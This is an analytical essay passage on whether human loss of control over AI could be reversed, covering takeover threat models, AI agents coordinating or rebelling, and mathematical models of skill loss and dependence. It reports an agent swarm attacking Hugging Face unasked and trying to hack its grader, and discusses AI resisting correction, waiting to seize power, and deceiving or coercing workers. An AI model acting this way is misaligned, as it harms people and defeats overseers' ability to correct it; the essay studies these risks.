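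A commenter on Kokotajlo's *The date of AI Takeover* objects that a point of no return depends on what people are able to do, and gives the example of a net of limited strength catching a falling ball. Suppose the ball weighs 1 kilogram and the net can stop a momentum of 20 kilogram-metres per second. The ball gains 9.8 metres per second every second, so the last chance to catch it comes after about two seconds, or four if the net is twice as strong. Kokotajlo agrees, and replies that the definition already refers to a particular group and its current influence. Different groups therefore have different deadlines. For example, a government that can close data centres has more time than a researcher who can only publish warnings. The commenter also doubts that influence would run out on any identifiable day, and Kokotajlo's post allows that it might fade over several years.

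Gardels's *AI Has Already Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition* quotes a July 2026 podcast in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell describes a similar early transition. It happens when the time left before a loss of control becomes shorter than the time needed to solve the control problem, and most of the people Russell talks to think it has already happened. If loss of control is five years away and a solution takes eight, people are three years short. Slowing AI development enough to delay the loss of control until nine years from now would give them a year to spare. People can therefore reverse Russell's transition as long as they can still slow AI down enough.

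The discussion of *AI timelines and points of no return* quotes a definition of a "soft" point of no return, at which people could in theory turn AI off but governments no longer have the political will. A commenter objects that political will comes and goes, which seems right. A loss of will is more like an overshoot, which becomes permanent only if something else makes recovery impossible before the will returns.

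### The warnings of September 2026

In early September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, publicly resigned and put the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a decade at 10%. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that two senior colleagues who stayed supported parts of the warning. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science work, put the chance above 10% and said the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. Samuel Marks, writing in a personal capacity, said researchers had only methods that nudge AI systems towards better behaviour. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) report in *AISN #81* that public attention surged in the following days.

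Anthropic's chief executive then called for a slowdown, giving two reasons in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026). The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The second is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the company Hugging Face, although nobody had asked them to and the targets were unrelated to their task. Agents sacrificed themselves for the group, and the swarm tried to hack the system that graded its performance. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

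The essay proposes placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, having companies in democracies agree to limit the pace of progress, and then seeking agreement with authoritarian governments. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk endorsed the call. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya objected that the plan would concentrate power in Anthropic. Anthropic's commercial interest is a reason to examine its proposals closely, but is less relevant to what the agents did at Hugging Face.

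In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei shares the fear of losing control but argues that the size of the risk depends on how people build and govern AI. Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable, but says that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. People who expect an early point of no return would answer that this promise helps only if Anthropic reaches that conclusion in time and its competitors stop too.

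Even if AI did not resist, no company controls the driver alone. Russell compares the companies' chief executives to players in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each would stop only if the others did. One of them told him that governments would step in only after a disaster on the scale of Chernobyl. In July, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called for tools to deliberately slow automated AI development. Such tools would strengthen people's control over the driver while they still have it.

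The estimates from Coxon and Hubinger concern how likely a catastrophe is, not whether people could recover from a loss of control. Someone could think a loss of control is very unlikely and still expect it to be permanent if it happened.

### Which premises carry the conclusion

The most disputed premise is the first, that AI systems will consistently pursue goals that conflict with ours. In a passage discussed under *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei calls the idea that an AI would focus single-mindedly on one narrow goal a "hidden assumption". A commenter replies that this idea is the conclusion of a careful argument. The Hugging Face attack is evidence that agents can pursue success in ways their developers don't want. It is weaker evidence for lasting goals, because it happened within a single test, and Veiga notes that people had disabled some of the guardrails.

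If an AI does have such goals, it almost automatically has a reason to prevent correction, unless it also has the goal of accepting correction. Many alignment researchers are trying to build AI with that goal. A later section covers experiments on whether present systems resist being shut down.

Whether an AI could succeed depends on its capabilities. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written before the summer's incidents, found early signs of some relevant capabilities, but not at levels that would enable a loss of control. Amodei's forecast of a botnet is more alarming, but it does not predict a permanent takeover either. He puts the initial damage at possibly hundreds of billions of dollars. That would be a disaster, but people could recover from it if they could still clean up or replace the infected machines.

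How an AI would keep power after taking it receives less attention than it should. An AI needs electricity, chips and repairs, and the people who supply them keep some leverage over it. It could therefore keep control permanently only if it could do without these people or force them to cooperate. People who hold this view can reply that a capable AI would have reason to delay taking power until it could do one or the other, just as the AI in the earlier example waits for better odds.

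The lasting knowledge of how to build AI adds little to the argument. It makes no difference once a takeover has succeeded. If a takeover fails, that knowledge will tend to make the driver rise again, much as the phosphorus load on a restored lake may rise when the nearby town grows. Preventing this would take lasting restraint, but people would still be able to exercise it. The conclusion therefore depends mainly on the premises that AI systems will have lasting goals that conflict with ours and will be able to overcome everyone who opposes them.

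### Whether one system would have to defeat everyone

Critics often say the argument assumes that a single system could defeat all opposition at once. Many companies build AI systems of similar strength, and governments will have their own. It seems more likely that AI systems would fail one at a time, and that people and other AI systems would contain each failure.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, examines this by asking when AI systems would have a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. Carlsmith distinguishes four kinds of this advantage, only one of which requires a single all-powerful system.

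| Kind of advantage | What a takeover requires | How people might prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent tries to take over | Keep the rest of the world strong enough to stop any single agent |
| Coordination | Several agents try together | Rely less on AI agents as guards, and keep them from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power within a short period, without coordinating | Blocking communication is not enough |
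| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power over a long period, without coordinating | Notice and correct each case before the next |

Carlsmith thinks avoiding the unilateral kind is possible and worth trying. But the most likely way to restrain a very capable AI is to use other capable AI systems, for example to defend computers against it or to monitor its work. Those systems and the one they restrain might together be able to overpower everyone else. Carlsmith adds that this is not necessarily so, because the agents may have no private way to coordinate. Simpler AI tools that do not act as agents, and technologies that favour defence, could also do some of the restraining.

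Even if AI systems could not communicate, a war or natural disaster could still give many of them a good opportunity to rebel at the same time. One visible rebellion could also prompt others, because systems that had been waiting might expect to share in its success or fear that its failure would leave them worse off.

The danger of uncoordinated attempts depends on how quickly people recover from each one. Suppose an AI escapes from its developer's control and people need two months to contain it. If escapes happen every six months, people regain full control between them. If one happens every three days, about 20 escaped systems are active at any time, even if containing each one still takes two months. If those 20 also slow containment, the number keeps growing.

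The reply therefore removes the need for one all-powerful system, but it requires many systems to go wrong together. The Hugging Face attack is some evidence that they can, since it involved a combination of models, and Amodei describes the swarm as a devoted collective. But all of those agents came from one company and worked on one task. Systems built separately for different purposes might not act together, though they could still share a flaw if their developers used similar training methods.

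## The view that control would be lost through dependence on AI

In the passive loss of control described in the opening section, people hand control to AI systems that don't resist correction, whereas an AI that takes control by force has to overcome people who try to correct it. Those who worry about passive loss expect it to be hard or impossible to reverse. Several researchers have recently built models in which dependence on AI has alternative stable states, as turbidity does in a lake.

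### Institutions that no longer need people

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do partly because people control them deliberately, by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions cannot run without people. A company needs staff, and a government needs taxpayers and soldiers, so both have some reason to keep people healthy, educated and willing to cooperate, whatever their leaders intend.

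If AI does the work, that reason disappears. Kulveit and colleagues point to *rentier states*, countries whose governments rely on income from oil or another resource and depend little on taxing their citizens. Such governments have less reason to give citizens a say, and the same could become true of a state that drew most of its revenue from AI companies. Automated security forces would remove another restraint, because a government with human soldiers has to consider whether they would obey an order to fire on a crowd.

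Deliberate control would weaken as well. People who earn little have little to spend, so companies respond less to what they want. Companies that profit from AI can spend more on lobbying and shaping public opinion, and the resulting laws can speed up the replacement of workers. Kulveit and colleagues expect losses of influence in the economy, culture and politics to reinforce one another until they are effectively irreversible, even if no AI plans it.

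The driver is the share of work and decisions that AI handles, and the state is people's influence over their institutions. People need that influence to limit AI, because a law against automation depends on the government still having reason to listen to voters. The argument is therefore mainly about the locked door from the opening section. It also gives some reason for hope if AI were removed, because institutions would then need people again. At least part of people's influence should return, provided that they could still do the work.

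### How dependence could build on itself

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe how the dependence might grow. AI systems start by writing emails, go on to run projects and whole departments, and end up managing supply chains that no person could. Managers who refuse to rely on them lose to competitors who do. As business gets faster, keeping up takes still more AI, and people who try to supervise the systems can't follow what is happening. People give power away through many small decisions that each save time or money, without anyone seizing it.

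Hendrycks and colleagues give three reasons why people could not easily reverse their dependence on AI. Shutting the systems down would cut off people's livelihoods, much as shutting down the power grid would. People would have lost the skills they need to take over again. And a country that took AI out of its armed forces would be no match for one that had kept it.

Some of these obstacles would not block every kind of reversal. A shutdown is most disruptive if it is sudden, and a country that phased AI out over twenty years would have time to train people to replace it. The military obstacle applies to a country acting alone and would shrink if its rivals scaled back at the same time. Lost skills could be a problem even after everyone had agreed to withdraw AI and done so.

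The power grid is also a reason to doubt that dependence amounts to a loss of control. People cannot do without electricity, but they still decide which power stations to build and what to charge. Dependence takes away the ability to stop a system, but people would lose control altogether only if they also lost the ability to direct and correct it. The view therefore relies heavily on the claim that people could no longer follow what AI systems were doing.

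### Whether people would let it happen

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that accounts of gradual disempowerment include only feedbacks that make matters worse. In these accounts a society slides towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, which would be historically unusual. Jedlička takes from the book *War and Technology* the image of an invention opening a door that people can choose whether to walk through. People who believe that AI is about to displace them may also revolt long before it does, just as customers who believe that their bank will fail can make it fail by withdrawing their money. Jedlička calls such an upheaval a "social singularity" and thinks it could redirect or even reverse the spread of AI.

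This dispute is about loop gain, the size of each round of change relative to the one before. Suppose a country moves 10% of its work to AI, and people's loss of influence then allows companies to move another 4%. If each later round is 0.4 times as large as the one before, the total levels off at about 17%. If the first 10% led to another 11%, and later rounds grew at the same ratio, the process would continue until no work was left to move. Public opposition lowers the gain, but nobody in this debate has measured either the feedback or the opposition, so it is unclear whether the gain is above or below 1.

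A defender of the argument can reply that opposition needs leverage. A strike works because the employer loses money while the staff are out, and it stops working once AI can do their jobs. Similarly, people who notice that they are losing influence would still have to act through votes, purchases or work, the channels that Kulveit and colleagues expect to weaken. Opposition might therefore succeed only if it comes early. Jedlička's list of neglected social mechanisms also includes some that would make reversal harder, such as lock-in and people's emotional attachment to AI.

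In *Gradual Empowerment?* (Marginal Revolution, 2025), the economist Tyler Cowen calls the argument one of the smarter ones on the subject but far from convincing. He asks when humans were ever in control, and expects AI to be cheap, decentralised and largely owned by humans. One person has almost no bargaining power against a society that unites against them, but societies rarely unite against anyone except extreme criminals. Similarly, AI systems would have to collude to disempower people, and Cowen thinks Chinese and American systems, for example, are unlikely to do so.

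Collusion matters less to a loss of control through dependence than to a takeover. Each farmer who bought a tractor stopped needing horses, without any conspiracy against them. Competition between AI companies could even speed up the loss of control. Nobody controls the whole economy today, but people have been fairly safe in it because it depends on them, as farming once depended on horses.

Cowen's point about ownership is stronger. Pensioners keep a good deal of political influence without working because they have savings and votes, and people who owned shares in an AI economy might do the same. But they would depend on governments continuing to protect their property and count their votes after ceasing to need them. Kulveit and colleagues also respond to the appeal to checks and balances, arguing that people usually correct one institution through another, as when voters make the government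 restrain a company, and that this fails if people lose influence in all of them together.

### Skill that can fall too low to regrow

It is hard to write an equation for people's influence over institutions. The existing models use something simpler, people's ability to work without AI.

Battu (2026), in *Automation and the Depreciation of Adaptive Capacity*, models the ability to deal with unfamiliar problems by diagnosing them, testing alternatives and changing course. People maintain this *adaptive capacity* by exploring for themselves, and lose it when AI hands them finished answers. Battu writes z for the capacity, which runs from 0 to 1, and s for the amount of exploring that people do. In the version used for the published examples,

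dz/dt = ηsz²(1 − z) − ρ(1 − s)z

The η term represents learning, and the ρ term represents forgetting. AI use, a, also runs from 0 to 1 and reduces exploring, s, according to s = s₀ − αa. Battu sets η = 4, ρ = 1, s₀ = 0.85 and α = 0.6, so exploring falls from 0.85 without AI to 0.25 at full use.

The threshold arises because z is squared in the learning term. The square reflects the idea that capacity builds on itself, because an hour of exploring teaches more in a workplace that still has mentors and good routines. When z is small, halving it halves forgetting but cuts learning to about a quarter, so below some level forgetting exceeds learning.

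Capacity is at rest when learning equals forgetting. For any z above zero, that means

z(1 − z) = (1 − s)/(4s)

The left side cannot exceed 1/4, and the right side reaches 1/4 when s has fallen to 0.5. AI use is then (0.85 − 0.5)/0.6, or 0.583. If AI use is above this threshold, capacity falls towards zero from any starting point. If AI use is below it, capacity recovers to a stable high level when it starts above a certain lower level, and collapses when it starts below that level.

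| AI use a | Stable high capacity | Capacity collapses if it is below |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.95 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.88 | 0.12 |
| 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.29 |
| 0.58 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
| above 0.583 | none | any level |

If people withdraw AI completely after its use has been above the threshold for a while, capacity recovers unless it has fallen below about 5% of its maximum, according to the top row. Recovery is slow just above that level. Capacity takes 18.5 time units to climb from 0.05 to 0.50, compared with 4.4 from 0.10, and from 0.04 it falls to zero. A time unit is the time in which capacity would shrink by 63% if people did no exploring.

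People would have some time to change their minds. At full AI use, capacity takes about five time units to fall from 0.95 to 0.046. If a time unit were five years, people could use AI for everything for about 25 years and still recover their capacity by withdrawing the AI.

Scaling back only partway is less reliable. Cutting AI use from 1 to 0.5 brings it below the threshold, but capacity then recovers only if more than 29% of capacity is left. A population with 20% left would keep declining at 0.5, but would recover if it cut AI use to 0.25 or gave it up.

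Below the 5% mark, the loss is irreversible in the sense used for lakes, because AI use cannot fall below zero. As with lakes, people can still intervene directly. If z were 0.04, better teaching that raised η by a fifth would lower the divide to 0.038 and allow capacity to grow, and the extra teaching could stop once z passed 0.046. If z were 0.02, η would have to more than double. Battu recommends apprenticeships, protected time for practice, and workflows in which people make their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's answer.

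The 5% figure depends heavily on the exponent. If learning grows with the cube of z and everything else stays the same, capacity collapses at an AI use of 0.37, and withdrawing AI no longer restores it once less than 24% is left. If learning is proportional to z, any surviving capacity grows back. The exponent represents how much harder a skill is to rebuild when little of it remains, and Battu chose it for illustration. Battu states that none of the paper's figures are calibrated estimates.

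A fall in capacity could easily go unnoticed, because familiar work continues as before. The loss matters when circumstances change and people have to abandon a routine that used to work. In the model, the rate at which they do this is roughly proportional to e^(−B/z), where B is the size of the obstacle. With B = 1, the rate falls by a factor of about 3.5 when z drops from 0.8 to 0.4, and by a factor of more than 6,000 when z drops from 0.8 to 0.1.

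Battu also expects people to adopt more AI than is good for society. Each user gets the immediate gain but bears only part of the harm from the lost capacity, like the two communities that shared a lake and each released too much phosphorus. But Battu assumes throughout that AI replaces exploring. If an AI system gets its users to explore more, for example by offering competing hypotheses for them to judge, α is negative and greater use raises capacity.

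### Skill loss against crowding

Battu's equation for capacity takes the level of AI use as given, but in *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption* (Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues, 2026), people choose whether to use AI. A person can work unaided and earn an amount equal to their skill, or use AI and earn b − cx. The benefit of AI is b, the share of people who use it is x, and c measures *crowding*, the loss of value as more people use similar tools and their work becomes more alike. Practice moves a person's skill towards 1, and reliance on AI moves it towards 0. People occasionally compare earnings with someone else and tend to copy those who earn more, while a few switch at random.

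As AI spreads, average skill falls and unaided work pays less, which makes more people switch to AI. Crowding pushes the other way by making AI less rewarding. Once average skill has settled at 1 − x, the advantage of using AI is

(b − cx) − (1 − x) = b − 1 + (1 − c)x

If c is below 1, the advantage grows as more people use AI, so adoption reinforces itself. If c is above 1, crowding outweighs this effect and there is no hysteresis. With random switching, c has to be slightly further below 1 to produce a hysteresis loop.

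Frigerio and colleagues set c at 0.25. At a benefit of 0.6, the advantage of AI is then −0.325 if 10% of people use it and +0.275 if 90% do, so adoption stays low or high depending on where it starts. If the benefit rises slowly from a low level, adoption stays low until the benefit reaches 0.925 and then jumps to nearly everyone. If the benefit then falls, adoption stays high until the benefit is down to 0.325, about 65% below the level at which adoption jumped.

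This calculation treats everyone as having the average skill. But people who work unaided keep practising, so they are better than average, and AI users see what these more skilled people earn when they consider switching back. To account for differences in skill, Frigerio and colleagues simulated 4,000 people and tracked each one's skill. If skills change about as fast as people switch between ways of working, and half of the population uses AI, those who work unaided have an average skill of about 0.75 and AI users about 0.25. Unaided work then pays about 0.75, compared with 0.5 in the simpler calculation.

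The general decline in skill therefore discourages unaided work less, which weakens the feedback. The loop narrows to between 0.79 and 0.96, less than a third of its earlier width. It disappears if skills change about 2.8 times as fast as people switch.

The width of the hysteresis loop would depend on people's habits. Frigerio and colleagues cite estimates that cognitive skills lose half their strength within weeks to months without practice. If people decide again every few days whether to use AI, their skills stay similar to one another's and the loop is wide. If they keep to one way of working for months, the loop is narrow, but the population can split into highly skilled people and people who can do little without AI.

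Counterintuitively, greater variety in what AI produces makes adoption harder to reverse in the model, because it weakens crowding, the only brake on adoption. When Frigerio and colleagues lowered c from 0.25 to 0.10, the benefit at which people adopt AI hardly changed, from 0.96 to 0.95, while the benefit at which they give it up fell from 0.79 to 0.65.

### Why the way back depends on relearning

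In *Skill erosion, individual memory and the reversibility of AI adoption*, Lambiotte (2026) uses nearly the same model, at first without crowding or random switching, and asks when others would copy one person who behaves differently. In a population of experts, everyone has a skill of 1 and a lone AI user earns b. Others copy the AI user only if b is above 1, so the threshold for adoption is b = 1.

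Returning to unaided work is harder. In a population that has long relied on AI, nobody has any skill left. Someone who stops using it, whom Lambiotte calls a holdout, earns almost nothing at first. The holdout's skill grows with practice, but they may give up and return to AI at any time. The population goes back to unaided work only if each holdout wins over more than one AI user, on average, before giving up. This happens when the holdout's average skill over the time they hold out is greater than b.

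If people reconsider how they work about once a week and their skills take about five weeks to adapt, the benefit of AI has to fall below 0.32 before they return to working without it. If they relearn twice as fast, those who try working without AI become more skilled before they give up, and the threshold rises to 0.49. Help with relearning therefore makes a return possible while AI is still fairly useful.

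The speed at which skills erode affects neither threshold, because experts have not yet lost any skill and a fully dependent population has already lost it. Between the two thresholds, the speed affects what share of people must use AI before the population tips into full dependence. At a benefit of 0.6, in a population whose skills have settled, that share is about 71% if skills erode at half the standard speed and 48% if they erode at twice that speed.

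The two papers' results are consistent. With weak imitation and no random switching, the threshold of return is c + k/(1 + k), where k is the speed at which skills change divided by the speed at which people switch. For c = 0.25, this formula gives 0.25 when k is close to zero and 0.75 when k is 1. Random switching raises these values to the 0.325 and 0.79 that Frigerio and colleagues report. For Lambiotte's case, with c = 0 and k = 0.4, the formula gives 0.29, which stronger imitation raises to 0.32. This agreement is a useful check on the mathematics but not independent evidence about people, because both papers make the same assumptions.

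Who has the remaining skill also matters. Lambiotte simulated populations that all started with 70% AI users and an average skill of 0.6. Some populations returned to unaided work, and others became fully dependent on AI. Skill held by people working unaided helped the return about three times as much as the same amount held by AI users, whose skill was still eroding.

A temporary advantage can leave a population dependent on AI after the advantage ends. Lambiotte started with a benefit of 0.6 and few AI users, raised the benefit to 1.2, as a period of low prices might, and then returned it to 0.6. These simulations included random switching, which moves the thresholds to 0.82 for adoption and 0.48 for return. If a time unit is a week, every population returned to low use after an advantage of 15 weeks, 30% stayed dependent after 16 weeks, and all stayed dependent after 17 weeks or more.

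This is an overshoot with a deadline, like the simulated warming of Greenland. The deadline depends on how fast skills erode. It is about 37 weeks at a quarter of the standard speed and 11 weeks at four times the standard speed.

The lock-in also depends on people not looking ahead. People in the model return to AI because they compare only present earnings. At a benefit of 0.6, someone who had lost all skill would earn more unaided than with AI after less than five weeks of practice, and would recover the lost earnings after about eleven. Real people often accept a temporary loss to learn something, so for skills that take weeks to relearn, the model probably exaggerates how far the benefit has to fall before people give up AI. If relearning takes years, fewer people can afford to wait, and the model may be more accurate.

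### A threshold in the capability of AI

Park, Kim and Han (2026), in *The enrichment paradox*, treat the capability of AI as the driver. People delegate more tasks when AI is more capable than they are and when others delegate too. If H is human capability and D is the share of tasks that people delegate, then

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

In the simulations, which measure AI capability relative to human experts, people kept more than 80% of their own capability as long as AI capability was below 0.80. At 0.90 they kept only 16%, and the steepest fall was at about 0.85. When people did a fifth of their tasks without AI, they kept nearly twice as much capability at 0.90.

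Making AI less capable again would not undo the collapse, because the state in which people delegate everything is stable at every level of AI capability. Removing AI completely would restore human capability, according to the equation Park and colleagues use, although they write that it could not. Without delegation (D = 0), people forget nothing, and their capability H grows even from zero, because ε represents what people can learn from scratch. With their value of ε = 0.01, H reaches 0.5 after about 4.6/α time units.

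That makes it a case of slow recovery, possibly very slow. Park and colleagues estimate α at 0.013 from school test scores in 15 countries. If the unit is a year, getting halfway back would take about 350 years. Many other things affect test scores, so this is weak evidence about the speed of relearning. Park and colleagues fit their rates of forgetting to measured losses of skill, but they describe the threshold as a hypothesis.

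### Which reversal each model tests

The models lower different drivers, so their thresholds do not all answer the question of whether withdrawal would work.

| Model | What falls again | Return while AI remains available | After removing AI outright |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battu | AI use | only if enough capacity is left, for example 29% at an AI use of 0.5 | capacity returns if more than about 5% is left |
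| Frigerio and colleagues | benefit of AI | below 0.325, or 0.79 in the case with individual skills | skill returns |
| Lambiotte | benefit of AI | below 0.32, or 0.49 with relearning twice as fast | skill returns |
| Park and colleagues | capability of AI | never, once people delegate everything | skill returns slowly |

In the models by Frigerio and colleagues and by Lambiotte, the hysteresis comes from people's choices, because they can keep using AI even as it becomes less useful. If a government removed AI, everybody would have to practise. With skills that adapt on a timescale of about five weeks, a person starting from nothing would reach 95% of full skill in 15 weeks. A firm ban would therefore restore skills even where a large fall in the usefulness of AI had failed to do so. In Battu's model, the hysteresis is in the capacity itself, so even a ban can fail to restore it.

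The disagreement comes from different assumptions about learning. Lambiotte, like Frigerio and colleagues, assumes that practice always closes the same fraction of the remaining gap, however little skill is left. Battu assumes that practice achieves less and less as capacity disappears. The first assumption suits a lapsed driver or programmer, who can consult books and colleagues, while Battu's suits a profession whose last experienced members have retired, leaving nobody to teach it. Frigerio and colleagues acknowledge that relearning may get harder after long disuse in some fields.

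### Skill and control

Nobody has calibrated any of these models to data on control, and none includes control as a variable. Skill is different from control. Most people could not grow their own food, but they still influence farming through what they buy and the laws they vote for. Soldiers may be as skilled as ever but lose influence if their government automates its army, because it no longer has to worry about whether they will obey. This second case is the one that worries Kulveit and colleagues, but the four models cannot represent it, because in them a loss of influence does not make it harder for people to limit AI.

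Skill matters for control where people have to check an AI's work or take over from it. An engineer who can no longer judge a bridge design cannot correct the system that produced it. Skill also matters if withdrawing AI is to restore people's influence by making institutions need them again. A government without AI would need administrators, but it would gain little by listening to citizens who could no longer do that work.

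## The view that lost control could be regained

Both previous arguments end with a loss of control so wide that nobody is left who can reverse it. The case for recovery starts from smaller losses. People often lose control of particular systems and usually regain it, because someone who still controls other systems can repair the one that failed. On this view, most losses of control over AI could be reversed in the same way.

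### Losses at one level and control at the next

Chin and colleagues think people need four things to be in control. They must be able to set and change their goals. Their system for reaching those goals must sense, decide and act as intended. It must also have enough capacity to cope with disturbances, and the goals of its parts must fit the goal of the whole. A fault in any of these reduces people's control, but repairing the fault often restores that control. A truck driver who skids on a wet road may recover, slow down and still arrive. If the truck ends up in a ditch, the delivery company can send another.

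Changing a goal can also keep one loss from causing others. A tourist stuck in traffic who can no longer catch a flight can still save most of the holiday by booking a later flight. A hospital whose AI scheduling system fails could postpone routine operations and still treat emergencies, if its staff can work without the system.

Chin and colleagues do not claim that every loss ends this way. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four flooded compartments, but the iceberg opened five. Even then, with enough lifeboats and a prompt evacuation, most passengers would probably have reached New York. A loss therefore stops spreading where people at the next level have their own means of dealing with it.

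Those means are much more reliable if failures are independent. Suppose a delivery company needs 90 of its 100 trucks each day, and each truck has a 2% chance of being out of action on a given day. If the trucks fail independently, the chance of losing more than ten at once is less than one in 100,000. If they all run on the same AI model, and a fault in it stops them all on 2% of days, each truck is as reliable as before, but the company fails one day in 50. The case for recovery is therefore stronger where people use many different systems than where one model does the same job everywhere.

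### Resilience and slow adoption

The best-known argument that people can stay in control of AI is *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but remained tools. In their account, greater capability leads to a loss of control in two steps. AI systems gain more power, and then people fail to keep it in check. Researchers who fear superintelligence tend to assume that nobody can prevent the first step, so they try to give powerful systems the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather limit the systems' power, for example by giving each system only the access its task requires, halting it automatically when it passes a safety limit, and making its actions reversible.

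They also expect AI adoption to take decades, because organisations change slowly. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly 40 years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners rebuilt them around production lines. If AI spreads at a similar pace, people will have time to correct many failures before much depends on it.

The factories also show how a slow change can become hard to undo. An owner who had rebuilt a plant around electric motors would have had to rebuild it again to return to steam. Still, owners depended on electricity without losing control of it, as people do with today's power grid.

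*AI is not normal technology* rightly objects that AI's gradual effects so far do not show that it is continuous with earlier technologies. Slow adoption also protects people only from systems that need organisations to adopt them. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) that an attacker can use AI to cause harm without waiting for any organisation to change. An AI acting against its operators would not need organisations to change either.

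Their main answer to such dangers is *resilience*, which means preparing to limit harm and recover from it. In the definition they adopt, a resilient system can take shocks and still keep its function, structure and feedbacks. Ecologists use the word in much the same sense. A resilient system can still have a threshold, since a lake can lose its resilience as phosphorus rises, even while the water still looks clear.

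Building resilience takes resources and deliberate effort. Kapoor and Narayanan recall that in the early years of internet worms, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and that defences improved only after billions of dollars of damage. They add that governments have so far done little to build resilience against AI. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) extends the resilience approach from catastrophes to more diffuse risks, which brings it closer to the worry about dependence.

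Some measures that build resilience could also make recovery harder. Narayanan and Kapoor favour openly released models and more competition, partly because applications built on the same model share its weaknesses. They concede that these policies might make a superintelligent AI harder to control, and advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. But nobody can recall every copy of a model once it is public, so changing course would affect only later releases. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although competition between armed forces is one of the main reasons to expect that countries could not scale AI back.

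Their confidence depends partly on a prediction that AI will not become much more capable than people who have AI to help them. As two tests of this, they predicted in 2025 that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events or at persuading others to act against their own interests. The forecasting prediction now looks doubtful. AI systems took the top two places in the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting contest, in September 2026, as AFP reported in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026). However, Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) found a statistical tie between the ten best bots and ten professional forecasters. On persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Giving to charity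 is not clearly against the giver's interests, so this does not refute the second prediction. The result still matters for regaining control, because an AI that is good at persuasion might talk people out of switching it off.

In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) responded to the incidents of summer 2026 with what they call a middle ground between the cybersecurity and AI safety communities. They note that most people in AI safety see the incidents as a crisis for alignment.

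### What AI needs from people

Another reason to expect recovery is that an AI that had escaped human direction would still need the electricity, chips and repairs that people supply. A turbid lake, by contrast, stays turbid without any help from its managers. A data centre cut off from electricity shuts down when its backup fuel runs out. Cutting off replacement chips would reduce its capacity more slowly. If a tenth of its chips failed each year, about half would be left after six and a half years.

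If a loudspeaker is squealing and people are locked out of the room with the amplifier, they could still cut the power cable in the street. An AI's dependence on physical infrastructure could likewise give people a way to lower the driver even when the AI ignores their instructions.

People can regain control by refusing to work only if they still do at least one job that the AI needs and cannot quickly take over. Suppose that keeping the AI running takes 20 kinds of work. If machines do 19 of them, people can still stop the AI by refusing to do the twentieth, but they lose this leverage once machines do all 20. Their ability to stop the AI would therefore change little as the automated share rose from half to 95%, and then disappear when the last job was automated. The argument is strong while people do most of the mining, construction and repair, but it is no reason to expect that people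 could regain control once robots do that work.

People would also have to act together and hold out longer than the AI. An AI could pay some workers and deceive or threaten others. The same power station may supply a data centre and a hospital, so cutting the power would harm both. If a data centre had fuel for a month, and the nearby city relied on AI to organise food deliveries and had a week's supply in its shops, the people would have to give in first. People's leverage therefore depends on how well they can manage without AI, and those who worry about dependence expect them to lose that ability.

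Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out that AI has no physical bottleneck like the enriched uranium that nuclear weapons require. The core techniques are well known, and publicly available models are only months behind the best. They use this to argue against trying to stop AI from spreading, which is different from stopping an AI that is already running. Unlike a bomb maker, who needs the uranium only once, an AI needs power and working chips for as long as it runs. But the lack of a bottleneck weakens the argument from physical dependence. If capable models can run on ordinary hardware in many countries, there is no single supply to cut, and people in all those countries would have to act.

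### Learning from failures

People rarely make a new technology safe without first using it, seeing it fail and fixing it. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible. If it broke traffic laws or stole the paperclips, its owners would shut it down and redesign it, and nobody would give it more important work until it had proved reliable. Whole industries can learn in the same way. After the Flash Crash of 2010, in which automated trading probably played a part, the curbs on trading included new circuit breakers.

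This view directly answers Yudkowsky's worry about the first critical try. If people can undo a serious failure, they can learn from it and try again.

Whether people could recover from every serious AI failure depends on how likely each one is to be permanent, as well as on how quickly people learn. As a rough calculation, suppose AI systems cause ten serious failures in the first year, and the lessons from each year cut the next year's number by a fifth. The failures then add up to 50 over all years. If each one has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being permanent, there is a 95% chance that people recover from all of them. If the chance of permanence is 1 in 50, the chance of recovering from all of them falls to 36%, even with the same rate of learning.

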